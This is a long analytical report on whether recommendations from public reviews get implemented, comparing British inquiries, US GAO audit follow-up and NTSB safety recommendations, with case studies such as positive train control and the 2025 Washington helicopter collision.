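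In 2014, a House of Lords committee made recommendations on the inquiry system. Ten years later, its successor had to ask the government to implement the ones the government had already accepted (Warwick, 2024, *A review of the House of Lords Select Committee Report*).

Ministers have made more progress with an online record, which the Grenfell inquiry recommended. In December 2025 McKee and colleagues found a government web page that linked to inquiry reports, with dashboards of recommendations for only four inquiries. Officials added at least three dashboards in 2026:

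- The Cabinet Office's *Fuller Inquiry* (2026) covers the inquiry into a hospital electrician who abused bodies in mortuaries.
- *Cranston Inquiry recommendations* (2026) covers the deaths of at least 27 people crossing the English Channel in a small boat.
- *Angiolini Inquiry recommendations* (2026) covers the inquiry set up after a serving police officer murdered Sarah Everard.

The Cabinet Office also updated its Covid-19 dashboard on 27 November 2026. Dashboards make it much easier to see what the government has promised and whether its account has changed. But the government reports on its own performance, and the disagreement over the Thirlwall table suggests that it may rate itself more favourably than an outsider would.

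Another solution is to keep an inquiry open after its main report to monitor the government's response. Sir Brian Langstaff did this with the Infected Blood Inquiry, which investigated how NHS treatment infected more than 30,000 people with HIV or hepatitis and published its main report in May 2024. Staying open allowed the inquiry to hold new hearings, and in July 2025 it published a further report criticising the compensation scheme. The government soon agreed to change parts of the scheme, though the inquiry may not deserve all the credit because campaigners were also pressing for changes.

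Most chairs could not do the same. Langstaff relied on terms of reference that covered the "nature, adequacy and timeliness" of the government's response, and ministers decide whether future inquiries get similar wording. Even an inquiry that stays open may also have to monitor several administrations. According to the UK government, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland each have their own group working on the infected blood recommendations.

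Thirlwall tried to make her own advice easier to check. She made 17 recommendations, compared with Bristol's 198, and the Thirlwall Inquiry's *Chapter 45* names a responsible body or sets a date for many of them. For example, NHS England has until 31 March 2027 to send hospitals a one-page protocol on what managers must do when someone suspects a colleague of deliberately harming patients. The government said in 2025 that it would abolish NHS England and move its work into the health department, so some recommendations may soon need a different responsible body.

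On the day the Thirlwall Inquiry's report appeared, the Department of Health and Social Care told Parliament that a full reply would come later (*Government response to the Thirlwall Inquiry*, 2026). The department also plans a single tracker for recommendations from major maternity and neonatal reviews. This should help hospitals that face overlapping demands from several inquiries, but the department would again be tracking work it is partly responsible for.

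The Australian state of Victoria gave the monitoring to someone outside both the inquiry and the departments. After bushfires killed 173 people in February 2009, a royal commission, the Australian equivalent of a public inquiry, made 67 recommendations. The state appointed Neil Comrie, a former head of its police, to monitor how they were implemented. Comrie later discussed this work in published evidence to the Lords committee. A separate monitor keeps the judge out of political arguments, but the government has to agree to appoint one, and the appointment covers only one set of recommendations.

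In Northern Ireland, a public inquiry into a green heating subsidy that ran far over budget asked the Northern Ireland Audit Office in 2020 to track its recommendations and report to the Assembly. The office has since reported twice, using its legal right of access to departments and pressing for evidence that officials had done what they said. One of the biggest difficulties was getting past departments' habit of "marking their own homework", according to Civil Service World's *A better inquiries system is needed to deliver lasting change*. Its author helped write the inquiry's report and so has an interest in praising the arrangement. In England, the National Audit Office has no role in following up inquiry recommendations.

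## US government audits: recommendations with years of follow-up

The Northern Ireland Audit Office followed up one inquiry's recommendations because the inquiry asked it to. GAO, the auditor that works for the US Congress, follows up every recommendation it makes, for years if necessary. By the end of fiscal year 2025, federal agencies had implemented 77% of the recommendations GAO had made five years earlier. That is far higher than any documented rate for British inquiries, though auditors and inquiries tend to make different kinds of recommendations.

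### From draft report to closed recommendation

GAO sends a draft of each report to the agencies concerned and publishes their responses with the final version. Some agencies take no position. In September 2026, GAO recommended that the federal courts regularly collect data on how they use their office space. The courts' administrative office neither agreed nor disagreed, and said it would consider the matter carefully. GAO listed the recommendation as open and said it would monitor what the courts did.

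After a report is published, federal law requires the head of the agency to tell Congress in writing what the agency has done or plans to do about each recommendation, though the agency doesn't have to agree with any of them.

GAO staff check open recommendations every year. They may interview agency officials, read internal documents, search the agency's databases or ask its inspector general, the agency's own watchdog. According to GAO's *Performance and Accountability Report Fiscal Year 2025*, staff must verify and document what an agency says it has done. A senior executive and a separate quality-assurance office review every recommendation that staff want to record as implemented. Anyone can look up a recommendation's current status in a public database.

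GAO closes a recommendation as "implemented" or "not implemented". It uses the second label when time or events made the recommendation obsolete before the agency did what GAO intended, according to GAO's *Government Performance Management* (2025).

Some recommendations stay open for years. In 2016 GAO reported that people with federal student loans, especially on the West Coast, had trouble reaching the call centres that handled their accounts. It recommended a minimum standard for opening hours. The Department of Education introduced one in October 2024.

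### Priority letters and lists of old recommendations

Each year the head of GAO also writes to the heads of most departments about the recommendations that most need their personal attention. GAO gives a recommendation priority status if it could save a lot of money, end serious mismanagement or fraud, or make progress on a problem that GAO considers high-risk. It sent 31 of these letters in fiscal year 2025, and for the first time wrote to the chief financial and information officers of some agencies.

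In July 2026, for example, GAO reminded Energy Secretary Chris Wright that his department still needed a full cost estimate for its programme to make plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear weapons. GAO also sends these letters to the relevant congressional committees, so a secretary who ignores one may have to explain why at a hearing.

Since 2019, the Good Accounting Obligation in Government Act has required agencies to publish their own lists as well. Each agency's annual budget request must list the public recommendations from GAO and its inspector general that have been open for a year or more, with a timetable for those it accepts and reasons for those it rejects.

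HHS, the US health department, had 767 recommendations on its list at the end of September 2025. GAO had made 324 of them, the oldest in July 2002, and 153 of those had been open for at least five years. HHS says recommendations usually stay open this long because they need a new law, more money or drastic changes to a programme.

HHS also disputes some of the count. It marked 34% of the listed recommendations as "awaiting disposition", meaning that it either rejects them or is waiting for the auditors to respond. In many cases HHS believes it has finished the work. The list alone doesn't show whether the auditors are slow or want better evidence.

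The law has made old recommendations easier to find, but there is little sign that it has reduced their number at HHS. In fiscal year 2025, the department closed 188 recommendations that were more than a year old, while another 191 passed the one-year mark. HHS might have closed fewer without the law.

### The government-wide rate

GAO's headline rate covers one year's recommendations at a time. The figure of 77% for fiscal year 2025 is the share of recommendations made in fiscal year 2020 that agencies had fully implemented by the end of September 2025. Until 2024 GAO allowed only four years:

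| Fiscal year | Years allowed | Implementation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 4 | 77% |
| 2021 | 4 | 76% |
| 2022 | 4 | 77% |
| 2023 | 4 | 75% |
| 2024 | 4 | 70% |
| 2025 | 5 | 77% |

The last two rows describe the same recommendations, those from fiscal year 2020, a year apart. The rise from 70% to 77% therefore reflects work agencies did in the fifth year, and it was larger than the usual gain of about four percentage points. But this batch was well behind earlier ones at the four-year mark, so the rise doesn't show that agencies have returned to their earlier performance. The pandemic may have been one reason this batch was behind.

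The measure excludes anything that happens after the deadline. The standard for call centre hours came too late to count. In October 2014, GAO recommended that the White House budget office include tax breaks in its list of federal programmes. The office did so in January 2025, which was also too late to count.

### Differences between agencies and subjects

Rates vary widely by department. In its letters of July 2026, GAO gave five-year rates of 73% for the Department of Energy and 67% for the Department of Defense. The Department of Veterans Affairs had reached 88%, according to Legis1, a site that covers Congress, and the Department of Homeland Security had reached 86%, according to the trade publication ExecutiveGov.

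Defense was already below average in November 2023. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported a four-year rate of 69% for the department that month, when the average was 75%. The gap has since grown to ten percentage points. The department also has the largest backlog of the agencies mentioned here, with 1,567 open recommendations in July 2026.

Rates for particular subjects are harder to compare because they cover different periods. By August 2025, agencies had implemented about 84% of more than 4,000 cybersecurity recommendations made since 2010, according to GAO (2026). Agencies had up to 15 years to implement the oldest of these, so the rate doesn't show that they take cybersecurity more seriously than other subjects.

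GAO's work on duplication and waste shows how much the definition matters. Since 2011 GAO has published an annual list of ways to merge overlapping programmes, save money or collect more revenue. GAO's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) gives the status of 2,148 of these proposals in March 2026:

- 1,538 (72%) were fully implemented.
- 124 (6%) were partly implemented.
- 486 (23%) were not implemented.

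The report's summary combines the first two groups and says that Congress and agencies had "fully or partially addressed" 77%. The government-wide rate is also 77%, but it excludes partial work. FedScoop, another government technology site, reported that 77% of the proposals "have been implemented", which overstates the fully addressed share by about five percentage points.

GAO also left out 165 proposals it had closed because they no longer applied. Including them would lower the full implementation rate to 66%. But the total includes 97 proposals new to the 2026 list, many of them only months old. Without those, the rate could be as high as 75%.

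### Why priority recommendations seem to be neglected

Agencies appear to do much worse on the recommendations GAO considers most important. Energy had implemented 73% of its recommendations after five years, but between April 2025 and July 2026 it completed only 5 of its 30 priority recommendations, or 17%. Other departments show similar gaps:

| Department | Five-year rate, all recommendations | Priority recommendations in spring 2025 | Implemented by mid-2026 |
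|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 88% | 29 | 2 (7%) |
| Homeland Security | 86% | 39 | 5 (13%) |
| Energy | 73% | 30 | 5 (17%) |
| Defense | 67% | 79 | 17 (22%) |

This comparison is unfair to the departments. The five-year rate includes the easy recommendations that agencies finished in the first year or two. GAO chooses its priorities from recommendations that are still open, so most of the easy ones have already been completed. Agencies also had little more than one year to act on the priorities, rather than five.

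A fairer test would compare priority recommendations with ordinary ones that had been open for as long, over the same period. GAO's government-wide figures allow a rough version. On average, agencies have implemented 70% of recommendations after four years and 74% after five. So in the fifth year they complete about 4 of every 30 that are left:

(74 − 70) / (100 − 70) = 13%

For the recommendations made in fiscal year 2020, the same sum gives 7 in 30, or 23%.

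According to its budget list, HHS started fiscal year 2025 with 782 open recommendations more than a year old, and 191 more reached that age during the year. It closed 188 of these 973, or 19%. This figure is approximate because it mixes GAO's recommendations with the inspector general's, and because HHS's year-end total is 18 lower than its other numbers imply.

Energy's 17% covers almost 15 months, or about 14% a year. That is close to the usual pace for recommendations in their fifth year and somewhat below the pace at HHS. Roughly adjusting for age therefore removes most of the apparent gap between priority and routine recommendations at Energy.

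Someone could do this properly by using GAO's public database to list every recommendation open at Energy in April 2025 and group them by year of issue. But matching by age would still not show whether the letters work, because GAO picks recommendations with large consequences, which are probably harder to carry out than others of the same age. If agencies complete these recommendations at an ordinary pace, the letters may be helping a great deal or not at all.

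In the table, the departments with the best overall records have the worst records on priority recommendations. This may be because a department that finishes most of its recommendations is left with only the hardest. Four departments are too few to establish this, and NASA does not fit the pattern. It had a five-year rate of 72% but implemented no priority recommendations between August 2025 and July 2026, according to a GAO letter quoted by the blog NASA Watch. GAO reported that the State Department completed 6 of 13 priority recommendations between April 2025 and September 2026.

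GAO's list of priority recommendations for the Defense Department fell from 79 to 53. The department implemented 17, and GAO withdrew priority status from another 16 and added seven new ones.

### What implemented recommendations achieve

GAO tries to measure effects as well as implementation, which few reviewers do. It attributed $62.7 billion in financial benefits to its work in fiscal year 2025. Before claiming a benefit, staff must document that the agency or Congress has substantially completed the action and that GAO's work helped cause it. The estimates usually come from outside GAO, which subtracts the cost of taking the action.

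The largest item that year was $16.6 billion from a pandemic loan programme for small businesses. In 2021 GAO found that the Small Business Administration had weak defences against fraud and recommended an oversight plan. The agency then introduced automated screening and checked applications against tax records, and so rejected many ineligible or fraudulent ones.

It is hard to tell how much of that saving is due to GAO. Fraud in pandemic programmes was a public scandal, and the agency would probably have tightened some of its checks anyway. GAO's rules require evidence of a causal link but not an estimate of what would have happened without the recommendation.

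Other recommendations can be implemented without any known effect on the public. In 2024 GAO recommended that the Defense Department plan how to assess its "warm handovers", in which staff personally connect someone leaving the military with another agency that can help. By September 2025 the department had a plan to survey participants and compare their later income and employment with those of other people leaving the military. GAO reasonably counted this as implemented, because it had asked for a plan. The department won't know whether the handovers help anyone until it carries out the plan.

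### Why the rate is high

Persistent follow-up is the most obvious explanation for GAO's high implementation rate. Agencies keep completing recommendations in the fifth year and sometimes in the tenth, long after a British inquiry would have closed. An official who knows that an auditor will ask again next year has a reason to keep working on a recommendation.

But GAO follows up on all its recommendations, so there is no group without follow-up to compare them with. Agencies might have completed many of the late ones without it. Follow-up also raises the recorded rate by finding work that outsiders would miss. The lawyers for the Thirlwall Inquiry could count a recommendation as implemented only if they found public evidence. GAO can ask for internal documents, so it would record a higher rate than the lawyers would, even if agencies behaved the same way in both cases.

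A second possible reason is that Congress controls agencies' money and sometimes acts on GAO's findings directly. In March 2025 it gave the Navy about $1 billion less than requested for new frigates, the cost of one ship, after GAO questioned whether the Navy could buy another on schedule. In fiscal year 2026 it cut the Department of Energy's lending authority by $10.1 billion, according to GAO, and passed more than 30 spending provisions that drew on GAO's work.

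These cases show that Congress can impose a financial cost, but not that fear of such a cost makes agencies comply. Every department depends on Congress for money, and Defense, which receives almost half of the spending that Congress sets each year, has one of the lower implementation rates. GAO's senior officials have also testified less often without an obvious effect on the overall rate. They testified at hearings 72 times in fiscal year 2022 and 46 times in 2025. The implementation rate was 77% in both years, although the 2025 figure allowed an extra year for implementation. Testimony is only a rough measure of congressional attention, since members of Congress and witnesses cited GAO's work at more than 185 other hearings in 2025.

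There is better evidence that the kind of action recommended matters. GAO often asks one agency for a modest change that it already has the power to make. In 2020, for instance, GAO asked the Federal Emergency Management Agency to tell grant recipients where to report suspected fraud. This required a few additions to a guide but took until January 2025.

Recommendations that need wider agreement are implemented less often. In the work on duplication and waste, agencies had implemented 74% of their recommendations by March 2026, while Congress had implemented 43% of its own. Congress has more power over money and law than any agency, but it has to assemble a majority, often against people who would lose out. For example, GAO has suggested that Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people, pay the same for a routine visit in a hospital's outpatient department as in a doctor's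 office. This could save $156.9 billion over ten years, but much of that money would otherwise go to hospitals.

Comparing Congress with the agencies doesn't isolate the effect of a narrow request. GAO can press agencies every year to comply, but it can't do the same with Congress. It also turns to Congress partly because some problems are too difficult for agencies to solve alone.

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which coordinates departments' budgets and management, offers weaker evidence that problems shared between agencies are harder to fix. In 2025 it had yet to complete 18 of 61 recommendations on measuring government performance, and 15 of the 18 concerned matters that cut across several agencies. But much of OMB's work involves several agencies, and GAO's summary doesn't show what proportion of the completed recommendations did too. Most of the open recommendations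 (11 of the 18) also concerned a single unfinished project, a complete inventory of federal programmes.

Finally, GAO may favor recommendations it expects agencies to accept. It has its 80% target to meet, and its policy is to make recommendations that are specific, feasible and cost-effective, and to address them to someone with the authority to act. This policy would have prevented some of the faults in the pandemic exercises, where nobody knew who was supposed to act. But the policy and the target could also discourage auditors from recommending a necessary reform that an agency will resist.

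GAO clearly makes some difficult requests. It fell short of 80% implementation in every year from 2020 to 2025, and HHS's list contains scores of its recommendations that are more than five years old. But these facts don't show how many awkward recommendations GAO's staff considered and never made. To separate good drafting from caution, somebody outside GAO would have to judge the difficulty and importance of each recommendation, as some of the statistical studies of audits have tried to do.

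GAO made 1,173 new recommendations in fiscal year 2026, 36% fewer than the year before, although it published almost as many reports and other products. The drop could have many causes, including a different mix of subjects, and the totals don't show that GAO has become more timid. The White House has attacked the agency publicly, but a GAO official told FedScoop in May 2026 that its work "hasn't changed". If GAO has mainly cut back on harder recommendations, its implementation rate will probably rise, but not until fiscal year 2031, when the five-year measure reaches the 2026 recommendations.

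## Accident investigation: the US National Transportation Safety Board

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and significant accidents on railways, roads, waterways and pipelines. Like GAO, it follows up on its recommendations for years but cannot force anyone to carry them out. It sends recommendations to private companies as well as public bodies, and a few have cost billions of dollars to implement.

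Congress created the Board in 1967 as part of the Department of Transportation. In 1974, Congress separated it from the department, which also sets and enforces safety rules, because investigators might have had to criticise their own colleagues. The president nominates the Board's five members and the Senate confirms them.

### How the Board closes a recommendation

The Board can issue a recommendation at any stage of an investigation. It addresses the recommendation to whoever it thinks is best able to act, such as a regulator, a state, a manufacturer or a trade union. According to the NTSB's *Responding to our Safety Recommendations*, the Board asks for a reply within 90 days, or 30 if the recommendation is urgent, and then for an update at least once a year.

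*Title 49* of the U.S. Code requires the Secretary of Transportation to tell the Board in writing, within 90 days, whether the department will adopt all of a recommendation, adopt part of it or refuse. The secretary must include a timetable for any promised action and reasons for any refusal. The Board publishes the replies in a free online database.

The Board then classifies each reply. NTSB's *Status Explanation* defines more than a dozen labels, but four cover the main outcomes:

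| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Open, acceptable response | The recipient plans to do what the Board asked but has not finished |
| Open, unacceptable response | The recipient disagrees or is too slow, and the Board wants it to reconsider |
| Closed, acceptable action | The recipient has done what the Board asked |
| Closed, unacceptable action | The recipient refuses, and the Board sees no point in further letters |

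The Board also accepts a different solution if it achieves the same aim. It can replace a recommendation with a newer one, or withdraw it if the recipient shows that it would not work.

Because the Board, unlike GAO, sometimes closes recommendations that recipients refuse, a rate based only on closed recommendations is more informative for the Board.

Agencies often think they have done enough when the Board does not. According to NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, the Board closed seven recommendations to the Coast Guard and the Transportation Department's agencies that year after judging their responses unacceptable. In six of the seven cases, the agency had replied that its existing actions were sufficient. The Coast Guard, for example, asked the Board to close a 2012 recommendation on testing its civilian staff for drugs and alcohol after accidents. The Board found that the Coast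 Guard's new policies did not require alcohol tests for civilians.

In the same year, the Board closed 36 recommendations to these agencies as acceptable, so the agencies had implemented 36 of 43, or 84%. If the Board had accepted the agencies' account of the six disputed cases, the rate would have been 98%.

### Implementation rates by type of transport

Recipients have implemented 82% of the more than 13,000 recommendations that the Board has closed since 1967. This looks slightly better than GAO's 77% after five years, but it leaves out recommendations that are still open. The Board has issued more than 15,700 in total, so the share of all recommendations that recipients have implemented is closer to

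0.82 × 13,000 / 15,700 = 68%

This is only approximate, because the Board rounds its totals and may not count recommendations with several recipients the same way in each.

The rate has been stable for a long time. An old NTSB press release put it at almost 82%, when the Board had issued about 12,100 recommendations.

The annual report also breaks down the recommendations that the Board closed in 2025:

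| Type of transport | Closed as acceptable | Closed as unacceptable | Share acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | 17 | 8 | 68% |
| Highway | 56 | 3 | 95% |
| Marine | 16 | 1 | 94% |
| Railroad, pipeline and hazardous materials | 24 | 0 | 100% |
| All | 113 | 12 | 90% |

These numbers are small and come from a single year, and the Board's own totals vary. NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* lists 67 acceptable and 9 unacceptable closures for 2025, so 88% were acceptable.

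The perfect score for railroads and pipelines is misleading because the rate counts only closed recommendations. At the end of 2025, the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates railway safety, had 38 open recommendations to which the Board considered its response unacceptable. The road safety regulator had 62 such recommendations and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had 60.

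The highway figure is also higher because the Board counts a separate closure for each recipient of a recommendation. In March 2025, after a container ship had destroyed a bridge in Baltimore, the Board urged 30 owners of 68 other bridges to calculate the risk of a similar collapse. Each owner that did so could add a success to the highway total.

Aviation's low rate is probably partly real. InvestigateTV's *Up in the Air* reports that the FAA received 1,396 of the Board's 1,752 aviation recommendations since 2000, and that nearly a quarter of those ended as unacceptable or superseded. The figure overstates refusals because superseded recommendations are ones the Board has replaced. Many recommendations to the FAA ask for new regulations, which take years and can impose large costs on airlines. In other fields, many recommendations go to trade associations or local bodies that need only issue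 advice or change a procedure.

The Board's rates also exclude changes that people make before it issues a formal recommendation. It recorded 356 of these in 2025, 320 of them in aviation. After a fishing boat struck an uncharted rock in Alaska, for example, the government's chart makers added the rock to the chart. Formal recommendations may therefore be harder to carry out, on average, than the investigators' suggestions as a whole.

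### Positive train control, 1969 to 2020

On 20 August 1969, two commuter trains collided in Darien, Connecticut, killing four people and injuring 43. According to the Associated Press's *Toll of railroads' speed control lag*, the Board then made its first recommendation for automatic train control. The modern version, positive train control (PTC), uses satellite positioning and radio. Sumwalt (2018), then the Board's chairman, told Congress that PTC warns the driver if a train is not slowing for a speed limit ahead. If the driver does nothing, it applies the brakes before the train breaks the limit. It can also prevent collisions between trains and stop a train from entering a work zone or passing through a switch in the wrong position.

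The Board kept asking for train control after later crashes. In 1990 it put train control on its first "Most Wanted" list of safety improvements, and it was still on the list for 2019–2020, though it had not appeared every year. The list has no legal force. The Board must have at least one open recommendation on each subject it lists, according to GAO's *National Transportation Safety Board* (2020).

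The FRA could have required the technology but concluded more than once that the safety benefits did not justify the cost. On 12 September 2008, a commuter train in Chatsworth, Los Angeles, passed a red signal and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. The driver had been sending text messages. Congress was already working on a rail safety bill, which became law five weeks later and required railroads to install PTC by the end of 2015 on main lines that carried passengers or certain toxic chemicals.

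Most railroads were not going to meet that deadline. They asked for more time, citing expense and technical difficulties (CNN, 2019). In October 2015 Congress moved the deadline to the end of 2018 and let the U.S. Department of Transportation give qualifying railroads up to two more years. In December 2017 an Amtrak train without working PTC derailed on a new route south of Seattle, killing three people. The route should have had the system under the original deadline.

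On 29 December 2020 the Federal Railroad Administration (2020) announced that positive train control (PTC) was operating on all 57,536 miles of route required to have it. This was two days before the final deadline, but five years after the original one and 51 years after the Darien collision.

### Whether the delay was reasonable

NTSB's *Testimony on Amtrak* (2019) reports that the Board had investigated more than 150 accidents that PTC could have prevented. These accidents killed about 300 people and injured about 6,800. The count assumes that PTC would have worked each time, but it is much better evidence than a general claim that the technology saves lives, because the Board investigated each accident.

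PTC cost railroads and public agencies more than $10 billion. If we value each life at $10 million, roughly the figure American regulators used at the time, the 300 deaths over 50 years come to $3 billion. Property damage adds about $0.4 billion. For the total harm to reach $10 billion, the 6,800 injuries would have to average almost $1 million each, which seems high given that some were minor. PTC also does not prevent most deaths on American railways, which involve trespassers or vehicles at level crossings.

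The case for PTC is stronger if it also prevents a rare disaster worse than any so far, such as a collision that releases toxic gas in a city. But regulators who doubted it was worth the money had a serious argument. The Board does not have to weigh costs when it makes a recommendation, while a regulator usually does before it makes a rule. Every refusal counts as a failure in an implementation rate, even if the regulator was right to refuse.

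The 51-year figure also overstates the delay, because GPS and modern digital radio did not exist in 1969. But some railroads used older forms of automatic train control, so the Board was not asking for something impossible.

### A helicopter route near Washington

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter collided with a passenger jet near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. The Board found that helicopters on a route along the Potomac River could pass too close to planes using one of the airport's runways. In a report dated 7 March, it urged the FAA to close the stretch of the route near that runway whenever planes were landing or taking off on it, and to find an alternative route for helicopters.

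The Secretary of Transportation acted immediately, according to the Board's annual report, and the FAA permanently closed that part of the route within days. The FAA had already restricted helicopters there after the crash, so part of the fix was in place before the Board asked for it. The Board closed only one urgent aviation recommendation as acceptable in 2025, so at least one of these two recommendations was still formally open at the end of the year.

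| | Helicopter route | Positive train control |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Inconvenience for some helicopter operators | More than $10 billion |
| Who had to act | The FAA | 41 railroads and their suppliers |
| Power to require it | The FAA already controlled the airspace | The FRA did not use its power, so Congress passed a law |
| Time from first recommendation | Days | About 50 years |

The number of railroads mattered because trains often run on other companies' tracks, so the equipment had to work across all of them. Luczak reports in *100% PTC* that nearly 100 organisations took part in the work, which lasted more than a decade.

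The helicopter collision was also the deadliest American air disaster in more than 20 years, so public attention, as well as the low cost, might explain the speed. But the Board made another 50 recommendations when it finished investigating the collision in January 2026, and progress on those has been much slower. Six months later, Jennifer Homendy, the Board's chair, said the country was "no closer today" to addressing many of the safety gaps, according to WTOP's *NTSB chair pleads for urgency from Congress* (2026). The NTSB statement also credited Congress with "significant, historic steps".

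One of the 50 recommendations is that aircraft carry equipment that receives other aircraft's position signals. Simulations showed that this equipment could have alerted pilots 59 seconds before the collision. Requiring it would impose costs on many aircraft owners, and AVweb's *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill* reported that the House and Senate had yet to agree on a single bill in July 2026. The investigators, the victims and much of the publicity were the same for both sets of recommendations, so cost and the need for legislation better explain the difference. Fading attention may also have contributed, since the Board issued the 50 recommendations a year after the crash.

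Even the quick fix came only after a crash that killed 67 people. The Board found evidence of earlier close encounters between planes and helicopters near the airport, so the FAA could have looked for the danger beforehand.

### What the Board depends on

The Board investigates frequent accidents that it can compare with one another. It has investigated more than 154,000 aviation accidents since 1967. From 150 similar train accidents, it could describe a recurring fault and estimate the harm. People who review pandemics have only a few cases to compare. A similar board for AI would need a steady supply of reported incidents.

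In 2025 the Board's specialists completed work on 529 recorders and other electronic devices and produced 210 laboratory reports on materials. Without a recorder, the cause of an accident can remain unknown. In October 2024 a streetcar in Somerville, Massachusetts, passed a stop signal at 26 mph over the speed limit and derailed. It had no camera facing the driver, and investigators could not establish why the driver sped through the signal. The transit authority began fitting cameras in April 2025.

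The Board has permanent staff who follow up on its recommendations. In 2025 its recommendations office analysed 132 replies and held 62 meetings with recipients and others. The Board can also repeat an old recommendation when a new accident shows that it still matters. Its report on the Boeing 737 that lost a door plug in flight in January 2024 contained 19 new recommendations and repeated five old ones.

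*Title 49* of the U.S. Code bars lawyers from using any part of a Board accident report in a lawsuit for damages over that accident, and limits their access to cockpit recordings. These rules should make companies and crews more willing to cooperate, although the Board can still criticize them publicly. In the door plug case, it blamed Boeing for inadequate training and oversight, and the FAA for failing to make Boeing correct repeated problems.

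These conditions help the Board find the cause of an accident and keep pressing a recommendation, but they do much less to explain whether anyone follows it. The Board has the same independence and legal protections when it investigates planes, trains and ships, yet its success in getting recommendations adopted varies widely. It recommended train control for almost 40 years with little success, until the Chatsworth collision led Congress to require it. The Board's persistence probably still mattered, because by then Congress had a specific remedy to write into law and decades of evidence for it.

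## Which features go with a recommendation being followed

The NTSB recommended both train control and the closure of part of a helicopter route near Washington, and it used the same legal powers and persistence for each. Railroads took 51 years to install train control, while the FAA closed the route section within days. Because the reviewer was the same, the reasons for the gap must lie in the recommendation, its recipient or the timing.

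### Ten cases compared

The table compares ten cases on those features. "Power to act" means the addressee could carry out the recommendation without much help or consent from others. The entries for cost are rough judgements. GAO's overall rate is the latest, for fiscal year 2026, and comes from its *Performance*. Crimson Contagion is missing because Covid-19 arrived too soon after that exercise for a fair result.

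| Case | Named addressee | Power to act | Cost | New law needed | Number | Duty to reply | Follow-up body | Recent shock | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise Alice | No | Yes | Low | No | 12 | No | No | No | Key actions unfinished in 2020 |
| Exercise Cygnus | Partly | Shared | Mixed | For some | 22 | No | Internal board, which lapsed | No | 36% done by June 2020 |
| WHO review of 2011 | Partly | Needed members' money | High | Mostly no | 15 | No | No | Mild pandemic | Four of six key items only partly achieved by 2016 |
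| South Korea after MERS | Yes | Yes, with the legislature | Moderate | Yes | Several | No | None specific | Yes | Most done within two years |
| Regulator for NHS managers | Yes | Yes, with Parliament | Moderate | Yes | 1 of 198 | No | No | Yes | Not done after 25 years |
| Fire guidance after Lakanal House | Yes | Yes | Low | No | Several | Yes | No | Fading | Not done after four years |
| GAO on HHS's disease data network | Yes | Mostly | Moderate | No | 12 | Yes | GAO | Yes | None done after almost four years |
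| All GAO recommendations | Yes | Usually | Varies | Seldom | 1,173 in 2026 | Yes | GAO | Seldom | 78% done after five years |
| Train control | Yes | Yes, but others paid | Very high | In practice | 1, repeated | Yes | NTSB | At intervals | Done after 51 years |
| Helicopter route | Yes | Yes | Low | No | 2 | Yes | NTSB | Yes | Route closed within days |

The recipient's power to act is the feature that comes closest to separating the recommendations that were followed from those that weren't. The FAA, the South Korean government and most of the agencies GAO audits could carry out the recommendations themselves. WHO needed money from its members, and the American railway regulator would have had to impose a very high cost on other people.

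But some addressees did not act even though they had the power to. After the Lakanal House fire, the coroner asked the British government for new guidance. The request was inexpensive to carry out and needed no new law, and the government had a duty to answer the coroner. Four years later, it still had not published the guidance.

HHS's failure on its disease data network is harder to explain, because GAO followed up every year, the department had to reply, and Covid-19 had just killed about a million Americans. One likely reason is that HHS had not put any one part of the department in charge. GAO had named HHS as a whole, and naming a department of tens of thousands of people helps little unless the department then chooses someone to be responsible.

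South Korea breaks the pattern in the other direction. It needed new legislation, usually a bad sign, and passed it within two months.

Ten cases are too few to show which of these features matters most. Eight features that are each present or absent can combine in 2⁸ = 256 ways, and the table contains at most ten of those combinations. The rows also differ in scope, since one covers a single stretch of airspace and another covers everything GAO recommends.

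### Evidence from large sets of recommendations

In 2015 the consulting firm Deloitte used software to analyse the text of more than 40,000 GAO recommendations made over 26 years. Government Executive's *Agencies Actually Pay Attention to Most GAO Recommendations* (2015) reports that agencies had implemented 81% of them. Agencies were less likely to implement recommendations that involved several agencies, data, healthcare or transport, and more likely to implement those on information security, education and equal opportunity. Washington Examiner's *Congressional watchdog’s recommendations usually followed, Deloitte says* reports that the pattern held whichever party was in power.

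The result for recommendations that span several agencies supports the idea that shared power is an obstacle. The other categories are less informative because a recommendation's subject is only a rough guide to how hard it is to carry out. A healthcare recommendation, for example, might involve making a form clearer or changing what hospitals earn.

The share of recommendations implemented also depends heavily on how much time has passed. Lips (2023) told Congress that agencies had implemented half of GAO's fiscal year 2018 recommendations within two years and 77% within four.

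Reviewers recommend follow-up more often than any other feature, but the evidence for it is mixed. Kwamena Aikins (2012), in *Determinants of auditee adoption of audit recommendations*, surveyed the heads of audit in American local governments. Managers adopted more recommendations where auditors tracked them, returned to check and had good relations with the people they audited. But the auditors were reporting on the results of their own work, and those who believe in follow-up may rate its results more generously.

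A survey of auditees gave a different answer. *Factors Influencing Public Sector Auditees on Implementing Audit Recommendations* surveyed 226 Malaysian officials whose job included acting on audits. Their intention to act was linked to their own attitudes, the media, their audit committee and an accountability index, but not to follow-up audits, which the researchers also tested. The results were somewhat different for what officials had actually done.

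*Impact of performance audit on the Administration* (Desmedt, Morin and colleagues, 2017) surveyed the effects of Belgian national audits between 2005 and 2010. It used ten variables to distinguish direct changes from changes in officials' thinking and from the use of audits to support arguments. An earlier Belgian study had linked impact to open communication, political will and how high the recommendation ranked among managers' own priorities. *Supreme audit institutions in a high-impact context* (Johnsen, Reichborn-Kjennerud and colleagues, 2018) used survey data from four Nordic countries. Surveys like these measure perceptions, so their results can't be converted into percentage points of implementation.

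Follow-up alone may not be enough to get recommendations implemented. In 2015, *Watchdogs Need to Bark About Their Recommendations*, by the campaign group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), compared two American inspectors general. Both offices were temporary, specialised and able to keep asking about their recommendations. The Defense Department had implemented more than 75% of the recommendations from the inspector general for Afghan reconstruction, while the inspector general for the bank bailout programme reported that fewer than 25% of its own had been fully implemented. Two offices are too few for a statistical test, and the recipients and subjects differed, but a threefold gap suggests that factors other than follow-up matter a lot.

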